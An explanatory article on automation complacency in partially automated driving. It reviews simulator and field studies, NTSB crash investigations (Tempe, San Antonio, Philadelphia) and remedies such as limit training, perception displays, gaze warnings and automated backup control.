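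People also differ in how much a recent error affects them. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) asked 70 students to rate their trust every 25 seconds during two simulated drives with eight takeover events. Some students' cars made no errors, while others missed four of the events or gave four false alarms. A clustering algorithm sorted the students into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to rise, 23 "oscillators", whose trust followed their latest experience, and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low or fell. One failure might make an oscillator more careful for a while but hardly affect a believer. But the algorithm also took into account which errors each student's car had made. The groups are not necessarily fixed personality types, because some believers may have trusted their car only because it had made no errors.

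The attention that a failure brings back may fade quickly once the automation performs correctly again, and not only in cars. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Some of its solutions visibly failed the automatic checks, while others passed despite containing a silent defect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution had come in between (p = 0.046). This looks like the same short-lived recovery, so it need not depend on anything specific to driving. But only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, people fixed about 39 per cent of silent defects before a visible failure and 40 per cent after one.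 If attention had merely returned to normal after the correct solution, people should have fixed about 39 per cent of the defects that followed it, not 9 per cent. Chance or differences between the people and tasks may therefore explain part of the drop.

How long a driver should stay careful after a failure depends on the record before it. With the same uniform prior as before, the expected failure chance on the next trip is (failures + 1)/(trips + 2). If each drive counts as a trip, the chance for Mishler's students was 20 per cent after three clean drives, 33 per cent after the failure on the fourth, and 22 per cent after three more clean drives. That is still slightly higher than before the failure, so it was reasonable for the students' trust to be slightly lower.

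Extra caution after a failure should last longer when the clean record before it was longer. In the earlier example, a failure on the 499th trip justified checking for roughly another 500 trips, which takes about eight months at two trips a day. None of these experiments came close to following drivers for that long after a failure.

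## Does the same thing happen on real roads?

On real roads, drivers do pay less attention when the car is steering, and in some trials their attention fell further over the weeks. Some drivers have failed to respond to errors that killed people. It is harder to show that the car's good record caused these lapses, because researchers can't control what a car does in traffic, and many missed errors do no harm and leave no trace.

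### A test car in Tempe

One fatal crash is unusually well documented because cameras were filming both the road and the person in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was developing a system to drive set routes without supervision. Until it could, an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, much the same job as a Level 2 driver's.

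The operator had completed this test route 73 times with the automation on. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. That look came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

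| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | |
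| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The car hit her at 39 mph. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

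Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond promptly when warned, even on a trip when she was often looking down, but the later failure came without a useful warning.

She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was paying attention to the car's tablet just before the crash. The video, the streaming records and the tablet's own data contradicted her. This is another reason to be careful with what drivers say about their own attention, particularly after someone has died.

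### Was it complacency?

The NTSB defines automation complacency as a drop in performance caused by "less-than-adequate monitoring of an automated system by a human operator", and it called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. The label fits by that definition, since no sensible schedule would allow 26 seconds between checks in a car that can reach a pedestrian in five seconds. One of the two works the NTSB cites for the definition is by Moray and Inagaki, who objected to the word "complacency".

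The NTSB also writes that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent. The evidence for this causal claim comes from laboratory research, not from this operator. Investigators analysed her glances on the crash trip but did not compare them with her first few runs, so nobody knows whether she had watched more closely at the start. She had put the phone in the console before the car left the garage. Perhaps 73 runs had taught her that she could do this without consequences, or perhaps she would have done the same in her first week.

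Some evidence suggests she was not unusual. Uber rarely reviewed its videos of operators, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Boredom would explain these violations just as well as trust in the car would.

Even a perfect record over 73 runs would not have justified looking away, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about one in 25 runs.

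The NTSB's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone was distracting her. It added several contributing causes:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, hardly supervised its operators and had no adequate way of dealing with complacency. About five months before the crash, it had also begun sending out one operator per car instead of two.
- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, and had a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.
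- Arizona did too little to oversee the testing of automated cars.

The design of the car mattered too. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the true benefit may have been smaller. Still, the operator's lapse was much more dangerous because Uber had removed the other safeguards.

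### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

Field trials are better than crash investigations at showing how attention changes, because they record drivers from the first day. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed 20 volunteers for four weeks in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The others drove a Range Rover Evoque that had adaptive cruise control but no automated steering. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had taken both hands off the wheel.

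Reagan works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its summary of the results, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reports that drivers were at first about equally likely to be disengaged with and without automation. After a month, those using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. The change was smaller with adaptive cruise control alone.

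They had also become more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to Reagan, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). But this is a multiple of a very small number. In a later analysis of S90 drivers, both hands were off the wheel for less than 1 per cent of the time on motorways. The doubling of disengagement is probably the more important result.

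By the second fortnight, drivers were more disengaged with Pilot Assist than without it. Getting used to the cameras over the month is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should have made them less careful when driving manually too.

The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), covered 29 drivers in three groups. Volvo updated the software twice during the data collection, though the researchers hadn't asked it to, so each group had a slightly different car. The percentages below cover all motorway driving above 25 mph, with and without automation.

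| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | Automated steering stayed on more continuously | Same, with more urgent warnings to hold the wheel |
| Using a phone or the car's controls | 5.4% | 5.5% | 14.4% |
| All tasks needing eyes and hands, including eating and grooming | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

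In the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), groups A and B had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. Group C's drivers, by contrast, were often distracted with Pilot Assist from the start and stayed that way.

Groups A and B fit the idea that drivers check less as a good record grows. But group A had ten people in the same model of car as the 2021 trial, so it may not be an independent repetition of that trial. Group C needs another explanation, unless the same process happened much faster. Reagan and colleagues suggest that its drivers spent a lot of time in the conditions where Pilot Assist works well. Their training was also different. A researcher had told groups A and B mainly what the systems were for and what their limits were, but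 had emphasised the benefits to group C and demonstrated the automation first. People may relax in less than a fortnight if an expert tells them a system is good and they then watch the expert use it.

Another possibility is that group C happened to include a few heavy phone users. Its drivers held a phone 9 per cent of the time, against 1.9 per cent in group A and 0.8 per cent in group B. The group had only nine members, so one or two could account for most of its phone use. One member steered with a leg for more than 20 seconds at a time at over 55 mph, with the automated steering off.

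Pilot Assist was not error-free in these trials, at least with its original software. A researcher who drove the cars noticed that the automated steering dropped out on bends, in tunnels and at exits without lane markings, though less often after the first update. Group A's drivers became more distracted even though their car regularly stopped steering. In the Munich simulator, drivers who regularly encountered the system's limits had steadier glances and responded faster, but an alert announced each limit. Drivers in Boston may have learned where the steering dropped out and relaxed everywhere else.

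These studies measured attending, the first of the four steps in catching an error. None of them tested whether drivers missed errors. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty motorway might still notice if the car began to drift.

### Where Tesla drivers look

Researchers at MIT have recorded Tesla owners in their own cars. These drivers had already used their system for some time. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examines drivers' glances around 290 occasions when the drivers switched Autopilot off on the motorway. These came from about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving, according to InsideEVs. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road more, and a smaller share of their glances had to do with driving. None of the 290 occasions was an emergency, so the study doesn't show how drivers cope with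 a failure.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a related study of 16 Tesla owners, examined whether attention fades the longer Autopilot stays on. Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, glances downwards and to the centre console increased to above 18 per cent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent.

This is evidence against fading vigilance as the main cause, because drivers don't tire of watching within the first few seconds. The clean record could still be a cause, since an owner who has used Autopilot for months brings that experience to every trip. The Volvo trials suggest that the same drivers might have behaved quite differently in their first week.

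### The drivers who stayed watchful

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), was more reassuring. Fridman and colleagues examined nearly 19,000 Autopilot disengagements. The drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, yet they appeared to take over in good time in what the researchers called tricky situations. The researchers concluded that trust in the system had not stopped these drivers from supervising it properly.

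This is evidence against the simplest account of overtrust, in which people given a Level 2 car soon stop watching it. It comes from ordinary driving, on a much larger scale than any of the simulator experiments. It is also compatible with the other MIT results, because a driver who checks messages on an empty straight but watches the road at junctions would be more distracted on average and still ready when needed.

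A common reply is that Autopilot failed often enough in those years to keep its drivers alert. If so, we can learn little from the study about a car that almost never fails. This explanation fits with interviews in which Tesla drivers said they were readier to take over with the error-prone Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot. It fits less well with the flight simulation of the early 1990s, where people kept missing the failures of automation whose reliability was constant but low. But those failures showed up as a shifted pointer, which is easier to overlook than a car that brakes for no reason or wanders towards a lorry.

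A more awkward problem with the method is that a disengagement usually happens because the driver noticed something and acted. If the car cut a corner while the driver was reading, and nothing came of it, there would often be no disengagement to examine. A sample of takeovers can show that drivers respond well to the problems they notice, but it is a poor way to find out how often they miss one, which is what matters here.

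### Two Ford crashes

The NTSB's most recent findings on driver attention, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), concern two nighttime crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free BlueCruise system ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Three people died in the two crashes.

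In San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had steered around it shortly before. The Ford's camera recorded its driver looking at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash, in three glances, and at the central screen for the rest. He had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, although he might have glanced at the navigation.

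The NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because the screen had distracted him and he relied too much on the automation. The distraction is on record, but the overreliance is inferred from his glances, two earlier alerts to look up, and evidence that he knew what BlueCruise could and could not do. That inference is reasonable, since few people would look at the road so little at 75 mph if they had to steer. But people also crash while reading screens in cars with no automation, and nobody knows how this driver behaved when driving by hand.

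The Philadelphia crash is very weak evidence for expectation mismatch because other things could explain it. The camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, which makes her seem similar to the people on Volvo's test track who looked ahead and did nothing. But a picture taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera could not distinguish looking at it from looking at the road. Investigators also estimated that her blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal standard for impairment, and she was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

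The NTSB (2026) said in a press release headline that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. Its statement of probable cause for the Philadelphia crash lists alcohol impairment first. Both can be true, but anyone who read only the headline would overestimate how much the Philadelphia crash shows about sober drivers.

Neither investigation established that a long run of good driving came before the lapse. The NTSB could not interview the Philadelphia driver or determine how well she knew BlueCruise. It does explain in general terms how familiarity could do harm. Drivers learn through use that the system copes with certain situations, such as a straight road with little traffic. They stop paying attention there, and then the system meets something it can't handle.

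The San Antonio crash fits that account well, whatever the driver's own history. Ford told investigators that it did not expect this generation of sensors to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at motorway speed. An owner could use BlueCruise every evening for a year without encountering a stopped car in the lane, just as the Munich drivers had never seen their car approach a barrier.

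In every earlier crash it investigated that involved a Level 2 system, the NTSB named inattention or distraction arising from overreliance among the probable causes. In Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. But a hand can rest on the wheel without the sensor registering it, and a driver with no hands on the wheel can still be watching the road.

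The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because these were all fatal or otherwise notable crashes in which a person had failed to intervene. Investigators of such crashes will nearly always find an inattentive driver, and they don't count the inattentive drivers who didn't crash.

### What goes unrecorded

Drivers tend to switch the system on when the driving is easy. Even when steering for themselves, people are more willing to pick up a phone on an empty motorway, so some of the extra distraction in automated driving must come from the road conditions rather than the automation. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only motorway driving above 25 mph, but motorway traffic still varies. A false trend could also appear if drivers learned over four weeks to save Pilot Assist for the dullest parts of the commute. They would look more distracted with it in the last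 two weeks without having become less careful.

The larger gap in the evidence is errors that do no harm, because in most cars nobody ever checks for them. We only know that the Tempe operator looked away for 26 seconds because a fatal crash later gave investigators a reason to go through the video.

Even serious crashes go uncounted. US regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83 per cent of the crashes it reported, so the gap doesn't show that Tesla drivers are that much less attentive. More than half of new cars from the other big manufacturers can now steer and control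 their own speed, so the NTSB thinks many of their crashes are missing from the database.

Overall crash rates avoid some of these problems because no one needs to know whether the system was on. The NTSB describes an IIHS study that compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. The automated steering may have prevented some crashes while inattentive drivers caused about as many others, or owners may have used the system too seldom to affect the crash rate. The study compared cars with and without the system, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

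Better records from the cars would help, but manufacturers don't always know that a crash has happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum.

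## What keeps drivers checking?

Reminders to look at the road keep drivers' eyes on it, and people who have seen automation fail in training tend to check it more. Neither the reminders nor the training ensures a driver will catch an error. The Department for Transport's review recommends clearer displays, driver monitoring based on physiological signals, and better education. Most tests of such remedies lasted less than an hour, but an owner may drive for months without seeing the car make a mistake.

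### Telling drivers what the car can't do

The cheapest remedy is to explain the system's limits before people drive. Someone who knows that the car can't detect a stationary vehicle has a reason to watch for one. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested how much it matters how this information is presented. With funding from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity, they randomly assigned 90 people to learn about the same Level 2 system under one of two names. The "AutonoDrive" materials emphasised what the system could do, and the "DriveAssist" materials emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility.

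The AutonoDrive and DriveAssist versions gave the same safety information, and neither contained anything false. But in the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head while the narrator read the system's limits quickly in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands in her lap, near the wheel. Participants then used Super Cruise, a hands-free system, to drive about 31 miles on a quiet motorway. A researcher sat beside them in the car, a Cadillac with its logos covered.

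| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands away from the wheel | 77% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Feet away from the pedals | 54% of the time | 70% of the time |
| Knew after driving that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% of drivers | 44% of drivers |
| Took over 5 seconds to take the wheel when the system switched off | 6% of drivers | 23% of drivers |

All but two of the 90 drivers understood before driving that they had to pay attention throughout. Even so, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane.

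The figures for hands and feet don't show that the AutonoDrive group checked less, because Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel and the researchers did not analyse where people looked. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a web summary of the study, lists the slow responses among its key findings. But the researchers' own statistical test, which used a cut-off of four seconds, found no significant difference between the names (p = 0.22). The system also beeped and flashed a red light as it switched off, so the study could not show who would have noticed a silent failure.

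The DriveAssist group had heard more about the car's limits than the AutonoDrive group, but a half-hour drive without incident undid part of that warning. Before driving, 27 per cent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62 per cent believed it. This group also became more confident about five of the eight possible collisions, while the AutonoDrive group did not change significantly. The two groups ended up closer together mainly because the DriveAssist group became more confident.

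Singer and Jenness suggest that a good overall impression of the drive made people think better of abilities they had never seen the car use. They contrast this with an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out potential problems, and one added problems the system did not have. Over three drives, beliefs in all three groups became more accurate. People in the simulator had chances to test what they had read, but those on the quiet motorway in Maryland had very few.

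Participants who learned about the system from a researcher's on-road demonstration, rather than from a booklet or video, were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043). When nothing goes wrong, a demonstration gives drivers a short error-free record of the system, along with an expert's approval. The most distracted group in the Volvo field trials had also started with a demonstration.

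How an automated car is introduced to drivers can affect where they look. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment by Körber and others, who introduced a Level 3 car with wording meant to either raise or lower trust. Drivers given the trust-raising introduction looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. But the drivers experienced only three possible handovers, so the experiment doesn't show how long a cautious introduction would keep working.

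Teaching every limit may also be impractical. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, DeGuzman (2023) points out that there are many to learn and remember, and that findings are mixed on whether knowing them changes how much people rely on the car. On Volvo's test track, some drivers hit a kind of obstacle that they had been told in training the car could not detect. Training also can't cover failures that the manufacturer hasn't discovered yet.

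### Letting people see the automation fail

Seeing a failure may be more persuasive than reading about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others only learned that it could.

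The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis. This measures checking directly and compares it with the amount needed, which is close to what Moray wanted. People who had seen failures in training checked significantly more. Checking was still often incomplete, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

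A control room operator who doubts a diagnosis can call up the readings and compare them. A driver may have three seconds and no readings to consult, so the operator's habit of checking may not carry over well to a car.

In the closest driving equivalent, a simulator experiment, 36 people prepared for a Level 2 car with a user manual, a placebo programme, or training in which they made mistakes, got advice on them and practised. The last group took back control more effectively when the automation reached its limits. But they had practised, so the benefit may have come from skill at taking over rather than closer checking.

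Even if the failures themselves help, drivers may learn only about the kind they have seen. The Volvo drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane hit the garbage bag about as often as those who had seen no failure, and in other experiments attention faded again within minutes. Training would probably have to include several kinds of failure and repeat some of them. A simulator could do that, but a dealer can't easily do it on a public road.

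### Showing what the car has detected

A display that shows drivers how certain the car is or what it has detected could also help. In a 2013 experiment, Helldin and others showed drivers bars representing the automation's certainty. According to Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers with the bars took over faster and trusted the automation less. Beller and others, also in 2013, displayed a human-like symbol when the system reached its limits. Their drivers took over with more time to spare, but trusted the automation more. Because takeovers improved whether trust fell or rose, a trust rating alone is a poor way to judge such a display.

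These displays work only if the car is uncertain when it is about to fail. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may show high certainty that the road is empty.

Colley and colleagues tested a more detailed display, which drew lines on the road to show the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. The lines changed from blue to red as the prediction became less certain. In the second of two online studies, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real traffic with one set of lines, both or neither. Those who saw the planned path trusted the car more (3.71 out of 5 against 3.41), but they did not rate their own awareness significantly higher or lower overall. Colley and colleagues write in the abstract that showing other vehicles' paths made people feel safer, but they report no significant difference in the results section.

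People who saw the other vehicles' predicted paths also rated the car's steering higher (5.93 out of 7 against 5.51), although the ride was the same for everyone and a human had been driving. But in the group's 2022 videos of Ulm, showing the car's planned path had lowered trust. Differences in the traffic or the graphics may explain the different results. Viewers in both studies had no failure to catch and no brake to press, so the results don't show whether displaying these paths would keep a driver checking.

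*From Awareness to Intent*, published in April 2026, tested displays during failures that the car gave no warning of. Its 48 drivers sat in a moving simulator that projected graphics onto the view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard then had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through it.

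Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the failures analysed, and the type of display made no significant direct difference. The paper nevertheless concludes that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a scale up to 7, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. This indirect effect was statistically significant for all three displays.

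Drivers' ratings of their own awareness are weaker evidence than an increase in the number who took over. The drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they already knew whether they had intervened. Someone who had braked for the pedestrian had good reason to report being aware. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

Drivers with both graphics rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those with only the boxes, perhaps because the view was cluttered. Trust was about 16 points higher with the planned path than with no display, and about 21 points higher with both graphics (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). People therefore trusted the car more while the display showed a planned path that would hit something. They may, reasonably, have liked being able to see the mistake coming. But if the higher trust led them to look less often, it could cancel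 the display's benefit. Every driver had also seen a silent failure during practice, so the experiment can't show how useful the display would be after months of good driving.

Drivers have to monitor such a display too. A box makes a pedestrian easier to notice only if the car has detected that pedestrian, in which case it will probably brake anyway. To notice that a box is missing, the driver has to see the pedestrian first. The display could still help at that point, because a driver who was waiting for the car to brake could see that it probably won't. Showing the car's planned path running through the pedestrian might make this clearer than a missing box, which is easy to overlook.

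The display can also mislead drivers. It might put a box around a pedestrian while the software that plans the car's movements makes a mistake, or it might not show someone the car has detected. And a display that has matched the road for a year gives drivers a reason to stop comparing the two.

### Warning drivers who look away

A driver monitoring system doesn't have to know that the car is failing. It only has to detect that the driver has looked away for too long. Nkusi and colleagues built theirs around two current rules:

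- UN Regulation No. 171, which covers the approval of new systems, calls for a warning when the driver looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time.
- The protocol of Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars in Europe, calls for a warning when the driver's glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30.

In the simulator, a driver could cancel the first kind of warning by looking back at the road for a fifth of a second, but had to look back for two seconds to cancel the second kind. With only the first kind, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for a fifth of a second, and so look away 96 per cent of the time without ever getting a warning. Adding the second kind limits the time a driver can look away without a warning to about a third.

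Reminders seemed to make drivers on Volvo's test track watch the road more. But 12 of the 45 drivers in Munich hit the construction barrier or came within 1.5 seconds of it, even though their monitoring system followed both rules.

One reason is that, in a city, a driver who looks away for just under five seconds can look up too late to stop. The Munich car was 5.79 seconds from the barrier when it passed the speed limit sign. A driver who looked down at that moment for 4.9 seconds would have broken neither rule, but would have looked up with less than a second left. At 30 km/h, the car would then have been about seven metres from the barrier, and it needed about 15 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. The driver could also have looked away for 4.9 seconds earlier in the same half-minute without getting a warning.

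Another reason is that the system does not detect anything to warn about when a driver is daydreaming, or is watching the barrier and waiting for the car to brake.

The experiment shows that following the rules wasn't enough to prevent late responses. It doesn't show that the warnings were useless, because every driver had the monitoring system. Without it, they might have looked away much more and crashed more often.

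Nkusi and colleagues recommend stricter rules for cities. A system could count a driver's glances that last longer than about one second, and warn drivers earlier if their glances were getting longer from drive to drive. This seems sensible, because individual glances appeared to lengthen in the group that saw no limits, but nobody in the experiment drove with the stricter rules. Careful drivers have to look left and right at junctions, and a system that treated each of those looks as a lapse would give many false alarms. Drivers might then start ignoring the warnings.

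### Making the car the backup

Every remedy so far relies on the driver to catch the car's errors. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tried the reverse at Delft University of Technology (*Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, 2020). In their design, the person drives, and the automation takes over only if the person looks away for too long. They argue that people probably drive attentively more often than not, so it makes more sense for a machine to cover a person's occasional lapses than for a person to supervise a machine all the time.

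The 91 participants, all students, sat at a desktop simulator for two minutes and 45 seconds while doing a number-memory task on a separate laptop. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle blocked it after about two. Some participants supervised a car that drove itself but did not react to either obstacle. Others drove with one of four versions of the backup, and the rest drove without any automation. The table leaves out two people whom the researchers excluded.

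| | Supervised the automation | Drove with a backup | Drove without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 51 | 12 |
| Obstacles encountered | 52 | 102 | 24 |
| Made no attempt to avoid the obstacle | 16 | 3 | – |
| Collisions | – | 45 | 0 |
| Time spent looking away | 75% | 54% | 53% |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise the third row. People who supervised the automation failed to respond to 31 per cent of the obstacles, compared with only 3 per cent for those with a backup. The two figures were measured differently, though. For the supervised car, the researchers checked steering and braking records. With the backup, an experimenter noted whether the person seemed to try to avoid the obstacle, and in five further collisions nobody could tell.

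The collision results are much less encouraging. Drivers with an automated backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while those without automation hit none of 24. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to steer or brake but couldn't get control back from the automation. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to technical malfunctions. A better prototype might avoid most of these. But a backup is itself dangerous if it stops drivers from steering around an obstacle they have seen, so returning control quickly is central to the design.

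The eye-tracking software also had an error that doubled the thresholds, so the backup treated drivers as distracted after three seconds of looking away instead of the intended one and a half. Cabrall and colleagues therefore advise readers to compare the conditions with each other and not to rely on the absolute figures. They also report that drivers with a backup spent significantly less time looking away from the road than drivers without automation (4 per cent against 7 per cent), but the p-value in their table is 0.068, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

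In two of the four versions, Cabrall and colleagues hid the car's backup from participants, reasoning that people can't rely too much on something they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference. Drivers looked away 55 per cent of the time with the hidden backup and 53 per cent with the visible one. Less than three minutes was probably too short for anyone to come to depend on it. Over months, an owner whose car kept steering itself whenever they looked away would work out that it had a backup, and would see that the backup had made no errors so far either.

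The experiment also gave some support for keeping a hand on the wheel. Among people who supervised the automation, ten of the 13 with their hands off the wheel failed to respond to the tree, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). Both groups looked away for about the same share of the time, so the hand on the wheel must have helped in some way other than keeping their eyes on the road, perhaps by reminding them that they could steer. Two people in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle a minute later. On Volvo's test track, a hands-on-wheel rule had made no detectable difference.

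A carmaker could also stop relying on the driver to catch certain errors. Super Cruise, for example, stops the car, switches on the hazard lights and contacts the emergency services if the driver ignores its warnings. That works only if the system detects that something is wrong. For silent failures, the car would need a separate safeguard, such as an emergency braking system that stays active while the automation drives. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that such a system could have prevented it.

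The case for such a safeguard is strongest where a driver would have only two or three seconds to react, because even a fairly attentive driver will sometimes look away for that long. But it helps only if it works when the main system fails, and two systems that use the same camera may both miss the same lorry.

### Which step each remedy helps

The remedies help at different points between looking at the road and braking.

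| Remedy | Step it can help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information about limits | Understanding that the car won't respond | An uneventful drive can weaken it |
| Failures during training | Attending, by giving people a reason to check | May not carry over to other kinds of failure |
| Display of what the car has detected | Understanding that the car has missed something | The driver has to compare it with the road |
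| Gaze warnings | Attending | They can't detect what the driver has taken in |
| A hand on the wheel | Acting, and perhaps understanding | Results conflict |
| Automated backup | Acting, when the driver doesn't | It can fail or get in the driver's way |

None of these measures does much to help drivers notice hazards. Gaze warnings can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but a tired driver may still overlook a vehicle that sticks out into the lane. Shorter periods of supervision might help, since most of the drop in detection in Greenlee and colleagues' larger experiment came between the first ten minutes and the next ten.

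Combining remedies makes sense when they help at different steps. For example, a driver reading a message might look up after a gaze warning but then wait for the car to brake. Adding a display of what the car has missed could help that driver, but a second gaze warning would do little.

Understanding is the hardest step to help drivers with during a silent failure, because a car that doesn't detect its own failure can't warn the driver to act. Leaving drivers part of the work may help. The Volvo drivers who steered for themselves all avoided the obstacle, perhaps because they already knew they would have to steer around it.
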